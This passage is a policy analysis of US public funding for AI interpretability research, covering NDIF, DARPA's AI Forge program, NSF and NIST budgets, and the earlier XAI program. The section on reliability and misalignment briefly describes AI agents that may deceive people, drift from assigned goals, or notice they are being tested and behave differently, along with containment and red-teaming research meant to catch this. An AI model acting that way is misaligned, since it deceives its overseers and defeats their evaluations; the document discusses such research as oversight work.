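1. A researcher writes code on an ordinary computer with NNsight, a free software library.
2. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It records the code as an "intervention graph," a set of operations that specifies where to read a value from the model and where to write a new one.
3. NDIF's server, which already has the model in memory, receives the graph and runs the model on the researcher's text. It carries out each operation when the computation reaches the right point.
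4. The server sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

One sample experiment gives Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth." The change lasts only for that run, so many researchers can share one loaded model on NDIF without disturbing each other. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets users run arbitrary code, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. In the researchers' speed tests, NDIF users didn't have to wait for a model to load, whatever its size. The experiment itself also ran faster on NDIF than on a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion weights or more. For smaller models, the time spent sending data back and forth outweighed the gain.

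NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. Award records on HigherGov, a database of government spending, show that the agency had committed $6.19 million of this by August 2025 and that the award runs from May 2024 to April 2028. That is $2.25 million a year if NSF pays the full amount. The true cost is higher because NDIF runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that is also part of NSF's computing program. Access is free for education and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and anyone can run the software on their own machines.

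At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $9 million in a little over an hour. Yet Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank no AI developer for funding, only NSF, charitable donors and a fellowship program. The theory of public goods predicts this, since most of the benefit goes to other people's research.

### Access to closed models

NDIF hosts open models, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B among them. Anyone with enough hardware could download and study these models without NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the service provides no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but say developers could offer the same kind of access to their own models.

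Bau and colleagues want the United States to make this a standard. They warned in March 2025 that researchers studying reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were concentrating on DeepSeek's R1 because OpenAI did not let them inspect the internals of its own. This had put a Chinese model, rather than an American one, at the center of the newest interpretability work. OpenAI has since released the gpt-oss models, which weakens the complaint, but its strongest models are still closed. The proposal would also benefit two of the people who made it. Bau directs NDIF, and Tom McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, which could sell more tools if more models were open to inspection.

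Bau and colleagues argue that NDIF's design prevents copying because the weights never leave the server. This has not been seriously tested, because the models it hosts are free to download and nobody needs to steal them. A competitor might also learn something useful from a closed model's activations without seeing its weights. Bau and colleagues propose that providers monitor use and limit how much data researchers can take out, which would reduce this risk but also give providers some control over the research.

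Outside evaluators already get some access to closed systems, on terms that the developers set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for the nonprofit METR. They worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future. But researchers whose access depends on a developer's goodwill have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

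A research grant can pay for salaries and computers, but it does not give researchers access to the inside of a closed model. For that, they need the owner's consent, a purchasing contract that requires access, or a law. AI Forge's terms on sharing results and on computing power may therefore matter as much as its budget.

### Whether public money displaces private research

Economists have studied crowding out mostly in other fields, and their results vary. In 2000, David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of studies and found that about a third reported displacement. More recent work by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen gives better evidence about cause and effect. Because governments may favor industries that are growing anyway, Moretti and his colleagues used changes in defense research spending, which depend largely on military and political events. They found that, on average, a 10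 percent increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5 percent more privately funded research in the same industry or company.

This result is encouraging because defense research resembles what the Action Plan proposes, but it may not apply to interpretability research. A government contract can help a company that is short of cash or unsure whether a technology will work. The largest AI developers are not short of cash, and they know more about their models than the government does. University grants also differ from company contracts, because they can affect private spending only if companies use the results.

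A shortage of researchers may limit interpretability research more than a shortage of money does. Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much government research spending goes to higher pay for scientists, because their number grows slowly. If a DARPA program hired experienced interpretability researchers away from Anthropic or Goodfire, the country might get little additional research, although more of the research might be public. Moretti and colleagues found that research employment rose with spending, so this outcome is not inevitable. NDIF's award includes training through a network of 63 universities and colleges, which should add researchers over time.

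No comparable study of interpretability funding seems to exist. Public grants are most likely to displace private funding when they pay for tools that Goodfire already sells, and least likely when they pay people to retest results that Goodfire and the developers have published.

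## What policy documents and the AI Forge program commit money to

Public money can add to private research, or displace it, only once an agency spends it. Most of the US policy documents that have mentioned interpretability since July 2025 do not oblige anyone to spend anything. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A recommendation, such as those in the Action Plan, tells agencies what the White House would like them to do. A strategy has about the same force.
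2. A budget priorities memo tells agencies what to favor when they ask OMB for money. OMB can trim a request that ignores the memo, but Congress decides what each agency gets.
3. A solicitation invites researchers to compete for money on stated terms. The government can still choose nobody.
4. An award is a contract under which the government has to pay for the work.

Interpretability has reached the third stage, through AI Forge.

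### The budget memos and the security strategy

The memo for fiscal year 2027, from September 2025, came closest to making interpretability a priority across the government. In it, the White House listed interpretability, controllability, steerability and adversarial robustness among its areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, which covers all three of the Action Plan's subjects. The White House also asked agencies in every field to support replication studies where possible, which companies have little reason to fund. The memo did not specify an amount of money for any of this work.

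The next memo, issued in July 2026, dropped this wording. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026), the directors of OSTP and OMB, set out priorities for fiscal 2028 that do not include interpretability. Their main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They write that the program is meant to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant."

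An official could use that reasoning to argue for or against funding interpretability. The case against is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own teams, and investors put $200 million into Goodfire in less than a year. But in a passage on AI for science, Kratsios and Vought also tell agencies to prefer work that industry is unlikely to pursue, including pre-competitive research, whose results rival firms can share because it comes before any product. DARPA describes AI Forge in nearly the same terms. The memo, unlike its predecessor, is organized by scientific discipline and national mission, so the omission of interpretability need not mean that anyone decided against it. An agency can still request money for interpretability, but it can't cite the memo as a reason.

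The term reappears a month later in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), but only in an appendix, where "Interpretability and control" is one of twelve subfields of AI and autonomy. The White House asks agencies for a dedicated focus on US leadership in each technology area, and an agency could satisfy that with research on drone swarms, another of the twelve subfields. The White House says the subfields are illustrations and more detailed plans for each technology will follow. The Next Web pointed out in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) that the AI plan is still to come.

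That AI plan is separate from the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the Action Plan said should prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. OSTP took public comments on the Strategic Plan in May 2025, two months before the Action Plan came out. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), from the federal office that coordinates computing research, says the Strategic Plan will map federal research over the next three to five years. The White House does not appear to have published the Strategic Plan by early December 2026. If it hasn't, one of the Action Plan's three recommendations on interpretability has had no visible result in 16 months.

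### AI Forge and its hypothesis

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge in close collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the statement that launched the program on June 1, bases it on the hypothesis that pre-competitive research on the three subjects "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies." This adoption argument goes further than the Action Plan's passage on interpretability, which was limited to national security.

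DARPA candidly calls this a hypothesis but has not published a way to test it. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's guide for research teams, lists several measures of success: new techniques, a lasting partnership between government and industry, shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. Adoption is not on the list, so the program could meet all its goals without anyone learning whether the hypothesis is true. To test it, someone would have to record which systems agencies hesitated to adopt and why, then check whether the new tools changed their minds.

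DARPA argues that the challenges need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so industry neglects them. This is in tension with the hypothesis, because research that gets customers to adopt AI sooner should be profitable for the companies that sell it. DARPA's answer is partly that it wants to take the early risk so that frontier AI companies will later invest in the same directions. The claim of neglect is also more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few companies are likely to study how a military system fails after hundreds of steps on a classified network, but several already study what causes a language model's outputs.

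The research agenda came from a January 2026 workshop attended by eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that they reached consensus on the challenges. It also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. The likely users of the tools and the companies whose models the tools might examine therefore chose the questions that universities are to answer. This makes it more likely that somebody will want the results. But the agenda also had to be acceptable to the companies, which had little reason to support a challenge that would require them to open their models to outsiders. DARPA plans to revisit the challenges every six months.

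### Who can apply, and on what terms

In June 2026 DARPA asked universities to describe what they could do. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), states that it was not a solicitation and that the government could not accept a response as an offer. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition that followed. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's online platform, describes the procedure. In each cycle, a university may send Riverside one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge. A Governing Council invites selected teams to a Pitch Day, hears their pitches and chooses the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winner. The projects, called Project Ventures, last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, including DARPA, NSF,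 the Navy and Cyber Command, but does not name the council's members.

Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. National laboratories cannot take part, and a company can join only as a university's partner, with Riverside's approval. Team leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign participants must each submit a justification and get approval before the pitch stage.

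The rules on results are much looser. Teams should release their work under Apache 2.0 or another permissive open-source license, which lets anyone who obtains the code copy, change and sell it. DARPA told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. The public-goods argument supports this kind of open release, which should also make the tools easy for agencies and companies to adopt. Chinese developers could use the published tools too, even though Chinese citizens cannot lead the teams that build them.

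Access to models is harder to judge. DARPA promises researchers frontier-scale computing power and models, and asks first-cycle applicants to estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need. Credits for a closed model usually buy text replies, which are enough for a behavioral test. Tracing the causes of a model's decision requires reading and changing its activations, and neither DARPA nor GovSignals specifies whether any company will allow that. Teams without that access will have to work on open models, which they could already do through NDIF.

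### The money, and whether anyone has received it

DARPA's request in June mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with "several" awards a year. The first cycle then capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries, student tuition and university overhead. Computing costs are separate. DARPA has not announced a total.

If "several" means six awards a year at the cap, two for each research area, the program would spend $9 million a year before computing costs, including $3 million on interpretability. That is a little more than the $2.25 million a year that NSF's grant provides for NDIF. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's overview of its AI funding, puts the agency's investment in the field at over $700 million a year. AI Forge's interpretability projects would cost less than half of one percent of that. Even if larger or more numerous awards doubled or tripled the interpretability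 spending, it would not be a large program.

The length of AI Forge's projects may matter more than their size. The strongest argument for public funding was that companies neglect long-term work, but AI Forge's 12-month projects fall within the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic's team now looks ahead. A team that has to demonstrate something to a council within a year will probably choose a method that already partly works. Kratsios and Vought recommend longer grants for transformative research, ideally lasting five years or more. DARPA expects a new cycle about every six months, so a team could do several projects in a row, but it would have to win funding each time.

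No award was public by the autumn. In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, and in late October DARPA's description of the program still listed no winners. It is unclear whether Riverside had signed any subcontracts by early December. The change in wording from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" may make later announcements harder to find under the program's original name.

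This is typical of the Action Plan as a whole. A Wilson Center audit of the plan's 103 recommendations found that, as of August 27, 2026, agencies had completed a public administrative output for 7, partly implemented 54 and begun work on 9. The Center could not verify the other 33 from public information. Most of its evidence was guidance, requests for information, solicitations and program announcements, and much less of it showed that agencies had spent money or changed how they buy AI. The article on the audit does not discuss interpretability or AI Forge, but by the audit's standards, a program with a solicitation and no known awards would presumably count as partly implemented.

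### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA defines interpretability as making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to people. This definition allows explanations aimed at users, which were also the subject of DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program, and does not require looking inside the model. DARPA wants "operational interpretability," meaning methods that work at scale, suit particular users and succeed on tests that resemble real missions.

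**Causal interpretability.** DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused a model's decision, how they will behave under stress and how they change while the system is in use. Many current methods find only that some feature of the input or the model correlated with the decision. Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Chicago and Toronto was a small example of causal work. They replaced activations and watched the answer change, but they tested one short sentence and a choice between two words. An operator would need the same kind of evidence for a long task in untested conditions, as a prediction before the system acted. DARPA also hopes researchers can use these tools on models trained on scientific data to extract ideas that people have not had.

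**Long failures without access to the model.** In this challenge, the team sees only the model's inputs and outputs. An AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, may misread a message early on and fail much later. Investigators can rerun the task with one step changed to see whether it still fails. Testing every step of a 200-step task this way takes 200 reruns, but if the failure required two errors together, there are 19,900 pairs to test. Any rerun may also diverge for unrelated reasons. DARPA asks for tools that monitor agents continuously, keep records that others can verify and identify a cause well enough to hold someone accountable. This challenge is the most relevant to liability and the easiest to pursue on closed models.

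**Automated explanations.** Experts now analyze models by hand, which is too slow when there are many models and they are updated often. DARPA wants automatic explanations for different users, covering images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. It warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method of translating activations into sentences already automates part of this work, but users still need a way to tell whether the sentences are true. DARPA therefore requires continuous verification, which may be harder than producing the explanations.

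An AI agent forms goals, makes plans, uses software tools and updates its memory, so an explanation of its behavior has to connect all of these rather than cover only the computations behind a single output. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its intended behavior, the interpretability tool should produce testable hypotheses about why. DARPA suggests behavioral "fingerprints" that would identify common kinds of failure or trace odd behavior to a particular stage of training.

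**Scientific discovery.** The last challenge is how people can evaluate AI-generated science when the AI knows more than they do. People can check results such as proofs and code, but evaluating others, such as a proposed explanation or a choice of experiment, depends on judgment or on evidence that will take years to arrive. DARPA proposes expert panels, AI judges and tests of whether those judges are reliable. Because the challenge is about evaluating outputs, a team could meet it without explaining how the model reached them.

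A team could therefore win interpretability money for the second or fifth challenge without examining a model's internals. Only the causal challenge clearly requires examining them, though the third and fourth would benefit from it. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals mentions reserving a share of awards for any challenge, so how much goes to interpretability in the narrower sense depends on what universities propose and what the council prefers.

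### Reliability, misalignment or both

Unlike the Action Plan's passage on interpretability, DARPA's guide mentions AI systems acting against their operators' intentions. The table sorts the fifteen challenges by the problems DARPA describes in each. "Reliability" covers errors, unexpected conditions and attacks. "Misalignment" covers models that pursue the wrong goals, deceive people or depart from their operators' intentions.

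| Area | Challenge | Need | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Causal diagnostics | Reliability | Predicting and debugging behavior |
| Interpretability | Long failures, no access to internals | Reliability | Finding causes and assigning responsibility |
| Interpretability | Automated explanations | Both | Explanations could mislead or deceive |
| Interpretability | AI agents | Both | Tracing goals and departures from them |
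| Interpretability | Scientific discovery | Reliability | Checking results beyond human expertise |
| Control | Steerable models | Both | Wrongly learned goals, and knowing when to ask for help |
| Control | Origin of components | Both | Errors and misalignment spreading between systems |
| Control | Secure containment | Mainly misalignment | The agent itself may be untrustworthy |
| Control | Intervention during use | Both | Correcting departures from intent |
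| Control | Predictive evaluation | Both | Real-world performance, deception and goal drift |
| Robustness | Corrupted training data | Reliability | Attack |
| Robustness | Adaptive attackers | Reliability | Attack |
| Robustness | Groups of AI agents | Reliability | Attack |
| Robustness | Systems that keep learning | Reliability | Attack |
| Robustness | Benchmarks | Reliability | Measuring resistance to attack |

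Eight challenges are about reliability, six address both needs and one is mainly about misalignment. Some could be classified differently, because the challenges on automated explanations and on the origin of components mention misalignment only briefly, and a causal tool built to debug ordinary errors might also expose a deceptive model.

The control challenges contain most of the material on misalignment. They cover building models that recognize their own uncertainty and defer to people, tracking what a system is made of, limiting what it can do, correcting it while it runs and predicting how it will perform. In the containment challenge, DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. In the evaluation challenge, it asks for "structured red-teaming to probe for deception and goal drift," which means provoking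 a system to see whether it misleads people or departs from its assigned goals. It also warns that capable agents may notice they are being tested and behave differently.

A safety researcher could submit much of a standard alignment agenda under these headings, so justifying the program by adoption has not excluded misalignment research, at least on paper. A council that serves defense agencies might still prefer proposals with a clearer operational use. There is no way to tell until DARPA announces some winners.

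### What the program leaves out

DARPA's hypothesis refers to adoption by industry, but none of the thirteen sponsors regulates banks, hospitals or power. Nine are defense organizations, counting the military services, and two more belong to the intelligence community or do research for it. The other two, NSF and CAISI, are civilian bodies, but neither decides whether a lender may use a credit model or a hospital may use a diagnostic one. Anyone can use AI Forge's tools, so they may reach those fields anyway, but the program has no one whose job is to know which evidence a civilian regulator would accept.

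Britain's growth-first plan gives civilian regulators a larger role. The investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the UK government, which published it in January 2025 and agreed to take forward its 50 recommendations. Clifford proposed continued support for the AI Safety Institute's research, money for regulators to build up their AI expertise, and investment in assurance tools, which check whether a system works as its seller claims. The tools' stated purpose was to increase trust and adoption. Under this broader form of the adoption argument, any good evidence about a system can serve that purpose, whether or not it comes from the model's internals. Clifford also wanted regulators to report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven growth, which would put more pressure on them to grant approvals. Like the American plan, Britain's is a set of recommendations,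 each of which still needed a budget.

AI Forge also places no duty on developers to open their models. DARPA instead tries to attract them with the prospect of more credibility in national security, access to university talent and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Shaping that infrastructure would benefit a company because it could influence the tests its own products will face. DARPA also told universities that company representatives who join the forum may see the universities' submissions for technical review. There are good reasons to involve companies, since they know things about frontier models that nobody else does, but a company that dislikes a line of research can decline to take part.

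The published terms also don't include a rule for acting on bad findings. A project ends with a demonstration to the Governing Council. If its tool reveals a serious defect in a model that the Army already uses, nothing in DARPA's guide or GovSignals' account of the procedure requires anyone to tell the Army's users, pause the system or explain why it stayed in service. Agencies may have such rules elsewhere, and a research program is not the usual place for them. But the guide mostly describes evidence as a way to support adoption and give officials confidence. In the challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to solve the security problems that follow, without asking whether they can be solved.

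The Wilson Center counts CAISI's evaluations of AI models among the Action Plan's more advanced results. CAISI has published reports on several Chinese models, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

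## What happened to the science agencies' budgets

AI Forge will probably fund only a few projects a year. Far more university computing research depends on NSF. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing, lists NSF as the largest federal funder of that research in fiscal 2024. In 2025, the White House named interpretability as a research priority and also asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

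A president's budget request is a proposal, and Congress decides how much money each agency gets. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own bill for the fiscal year, which starts on October 1, and both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it. If they miss that date, they usually pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly their previous funding level. NSF then divides its appropriation among its directorates, which cover fields such as biology or computing, and their staff decide which proposals to fund. A research priority can lose its money at any of these stages.

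Congress also passes authorizations, which permit spending but do not provide it. It authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, and the White House requested $4.0 billion. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding. If the bill passes, CAISI will still need an appropriation.

### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

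| Fiscal year and stage | NSF ($ million) | NIST ($ million) | CAISI, within NIST ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 enacted | 9,060 | 1,157 | – |
| 2026 requested | 3,900 | 833 | – |
| 2026 enacted | 8,750 | 1,847 | About 11 |
| 2027 requested | 3,963 | 854 | 27 |
| 2027 House committee bill, May 2026 | 7,000 | About 1,000 | – |
| 2027 Senate committee draft, November 2026 | 8,800 | 1,100 | – |
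| 2027 enacted, as of early December 2026 | Stopgap only | Stopgap only | Stopgap only |

Most of these figures come from the House Science Committee. The NIST request for 2026 is from ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Separate figures for CAISI are rarely published, and its 2026 figure here is the 2027 request minus the increase included in that request.

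The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent for 2026, and Congress cut it by 3.4 percent from the enacted 2025 level. Zhang (2026) writes in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that Congress "soundly rejected" the request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, President Trump had used a rule about emergency funds to cancel $234 million of NSF's 2025 money after Congress enacted it. The 2026 appropriation was less than 1 percent below what remained.

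The figures for NIST need a similar correction. Its 2026 total includes about $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress chose. Excluding those projects, NIST received about $1.18 billion, and the White House's proposed cut for 2027 is 28 percent rather than 54 percent.

For 2027, the White House again asked for less than half of NSF's current budget. House Republicans proposed a 20 percent cut, much smaller than the president's (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). The full House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate committee, which Republicans also lead, did not propose its budget until November, when it called for a small increase. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related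 Agencies, 2027*, presents the money for NSF and NIST as a way to keep the country ahead in fields that include AI. The stopgap law expires on December 11 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*), so in early December nobody knows how much money either agency will have for the rest of the year.

### Fewer grants from a nearly level budget

Congress protected NSF's total budget, but researchers still received fewer grants. In April 2025, NSF began canceling grants that no longer fit its priorities, including work on misinformation, a subject many computer scientists study. By early May it had halted grants and its director had resigned, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). NSF awarded 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, a 21 percent decrease, according to AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineers. There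 seems to be no official count of how many of the canceled grants were in AI.

NSF awarded grants even more slowly at the start of the next year. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) cites a count by the group Grant Witness that found only 613 new grants by April 2026, about a fifth of the usual number at that point in the year. The shortfall affected every directorate, including computing. In July, members of Congress asked Kratsios, OSTP's director, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios was not aware of the details but said NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

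NSF also has less money for the staff who process grants. The account that pays for them and for support services fell 21 percent, from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026. President Trump dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board in April 2026. The acting director leaves at the end of the year, and a Senate committee chair has canceled the vote on the nominee for permanent director, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026). OMB has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. The stopgap law freezes this rule until December 11, according to the University of Washington.

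NSF's leaders can also move money between fields without changing the total. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared 2024 and 2026, two years in which Congress gave NSF's main research account the same $7.18 billion. The newest directorate, which works on turning research into technology, gained $283 million. The six older ones, including computing, together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Congress had instructed NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level, but all six were cut by more than that.

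### Whether AI was spared

The White House promised in May 2025 that its budget "maintains funding for research in artificial intelligence" at key agencies. NSF's *Summary Tables* for the 2026 request partly support this. The request included $655.2 million for AI, 3.1 percent more than NSF spent on it in 2024, but would have cut the agency's overall funding by more than half.

The increase would have gone to fields outside computer science. Biology, geosciences and the physical sciences would have gained about $69 million between them, probably for using AI more than for studying it. AI funding in the computing directorate, the most likely home for interpretability research, would have fallen 17 percent, from $342 million to $285 million. The directorate's whole budget would have shrunk from $989 million to $346 million. If all of its AI funding is part of those totals, funding for everything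 else it supports would have dropped from about $647 million to $62 million.

For 2027, the White House again requested $655.2 million for AI at NSF. Zhang reports this as a 32 percent cut, because the comparison is now with 2025 instead of 2024. That implies NSF counted roughly $960 million as AI spending in 2025, about 50 percent more than in 2024. NSF may really have spent more, or its staff may have applied the label to more projects once AI became a priority. The published totals don't show which, and according to a footnote in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the amounts may overlap with other topics. The 2027 request would still have cut AI proportionally less than the computing directorate as a whole, which faced a 63 percent cut.

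AI did better at NIST, where the White House requested $73 million for it in 2027, up from $56 million, while proposing cuts to quantum science and biotechnology. Nearly all of the increase would go to CAISI, whose budget would more than double. CAISI would spend about $11 million of the new money on evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and another $5 million on publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values." Some of these evaluations might use interpretability tools, but the stated purposes do not include developing any.

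### Looking for interpretability in the accounts

NSF reports AI as a theme that cuts across its directorates and has no appropriation of its own. It lists "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among more than a dozen topics it supports, without giving an amount for any of them. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) reports computing research across the government in twelve categories. One is AI, with a request of $2.8 billion for 2026. There is no category for interpretability, so agencies could double or halve their spending on it without changing any published figure.

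Award databases come closer, since they list the recipient, the amount and a summary of each project. Outsiders can use them to see how much of NDIF's grant NSF has committed so far. Someone could search the summaries for "interpretability" and add up the grants, but the total would include grants to biologists who want a statistical model they can read and miss grants to researchers who study a network's internals under another name. If a $1.2 million grant has four aims and only one is interpretability, whoever is counting also has to decide whether to include the full amount or only $300,000. Reading every summary and making these decisions consistently would at least show whether spending was rising or falling.

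Budget figures are better evidence of commitment than a memo because they show what an administration will give up to pay for its priorities, but they are easy to misread. A budget request shows what the White House wants, yet the White House risks little by requesting something Congress is likely to reject. Awards show that money has moved, though not why. NSF's slow start on awards in 2026 could reflect a lack of interest in the research, a shortage of staff or a wish to review grants more closely. Award databases also leave out good proposals that NSF rejected.

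### The Genesis Mission

The administration has funded the use of AI in science much more generously. On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The Energy Department leads this effort, which connects government supercomputers, laboratories and data to AI systems. AI Forge's first projects are limited to $1.5 million each, excluding computing costs, so $5 billion would pay for more than 3,300 projects at that limit.

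Most Genesis projects are not large, however. The Energy Department chose the first 278 from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The biggest, on AI and nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the money announced for all 278, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The others therefore average a little under $0.9 million, which is less than a university could get from AI Forge. The programs differ in how many projects they can support.

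The $5 billion is also not all new money. Kratsios told Congress that it would come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. The Pentagon's share includes more than $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, and Congress has not yet passed a full budget for that year.

Some of this money may reach interpretability indirectly. A physicist who relies on an AI model's predictions about a reactor has good reason to find out when they fail, and could spend part of a grant on that. But a team would have to justify the work by the science it speeds up, since that is the program's goal. The funding gap shows that the administration is paying scientists directly to adopt AI, without waiting for research to explain how the models work. It does not prove that interpretability is underfunded, since one good tool can serve many users.

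### Targeted or broad funding

The administration defends smaller budgets by arguing that well-chosen investments achieve more than broad ones. The National Science and Technology Council describes the government's AI spending as "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven," and as a complement to what industry does. In a July 2026 report, Kratsios argued that federal money goes too readily to established institutions and that peer review works against bold ideas. One remedy would be "golden tickets," which would let a single reviewer get an unconventional proposal funded. Under the 2027 request, NSF's average research grant would also grow by 14 percent.

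This could work well for a small, young field. NDIF serves researchers at many universities with one grant. A reviewer with a golden ticket might also take a chance on the long-term interpretability work that company teams have set aside. But officials have to pick the right targets, and so far they have seldom picked interpretability. In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million, with Capital One and Intel as partners, for five AI research institutes and a central hub. It named mental health, materials, education, drug development and human-AI collaboration as the areas of research, and only the last is close to interpretability.

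NSF would award 2,100 research grants in 2027, compared with 5,800 in 2025. The grants would be larger, but total spending on new grants would still fall by about 59 percent. The share of proposals funded would drop from 18 to 7 percent. Strong proposals would probably be rejected along with weak ones, since NSF's director told Congress in 2021 that the agency could afford only half of the proposals that deserved support.

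Critics worry most about the supply of researchers. The Ecological Society of America (2026) warned that the number of people NSF supports would fall from over 305,000 to around 94,000. These figures include schoolteachers and students, so they overstate the loss of scientists. Stronger evidence for the critics' concern is the White House's proposal to cut NSF's main graduate fellowship program by 43 percent, although Kratsios's report praises the same program as a success that the government should expand.

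The critics' forecast assumes requested cuts that Congress rejected for 2026 and that neither committee has adopted for 2027. But the number of new fellowships fell steeply in 2025, when no such cut had become law. Training a researcher takes several years, so a targeted program with short projects, such as AI Forge, depends on people already trained through broader funding.

In response, NSF has proposed that companies share the cost of fellowships in return for research apprenticeships. AI developers could well want to sponsor students in interpretability. They would also have a say in what those students work on, which could favor short-term problems.

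## Explainable AI programs from 2016 to 2022 and what user experiments found

DARPA has funded research based on a version of the adoption argument before. Its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program began in 2017 and was due to run for four years. Over roughly the same period, researchers tested on thousands of people whether explanations help them use AI well. AI Forge has no published results yet, so this older work is the closest evidence on what a government gets when it funds more understandable AI.

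### DARPA's XAI program

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives a rationale much like the Action Plan's. DARPA expected autonomous systems to bring large benefits but thought their inability to explain their decisions would limit their effectiveness, especially in the military. It wanted end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. An end user could be, for example, an intelligence analyst deciding whether an algorithm's recommendation deserves a closer look, or a test operator working out which missions suit a new autonomous vehicle.

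Relying on an AI system "appropriately" is a demanding standard because it means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An analyst who always trusts the system does not meet that standard. DARPA (2019) described the aim differently in its budget justification to Congress, writing that AI systems had to explain themselves so that developers, users and senior leaders would "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. This is the adoption argument, and a program could meet this aim by making people more confident than they should be.

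DARPA reported that the XAI program cost $11.1 million in fiscal 2017, $17.4 million in 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019. It requested $26.1 million for 2020, which would bring the four-year total to about $73 million if Congress granted the full amount. The 2019 figure is about twice what six AI Forge awards a year would cost at the current cap. XAI's awards could also be larger and longer than AI Forge's. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, about five times the cap on an AI Forge project.

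Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe 11 teams that built systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The builders worked on sorting intelligence data, on controlling autonomous systems, or on both. They had three strategies to draw on:

- **Deep explanation** changes how a neural network learns, so that it picks up features people can recognize or produces an explanation along with its answer.
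- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something easier to follow, such as a short list of rules.
- **Model induction** treats the original model as a black box and fits a simpler model to its behavior. LIME, a popular tool of this kind, deletes different words from a text, records how the prediction changes and scores each word by its effect.

None of these strategies required anyone to work out how an existing network computes its answers, as interpretability researchers try to do.

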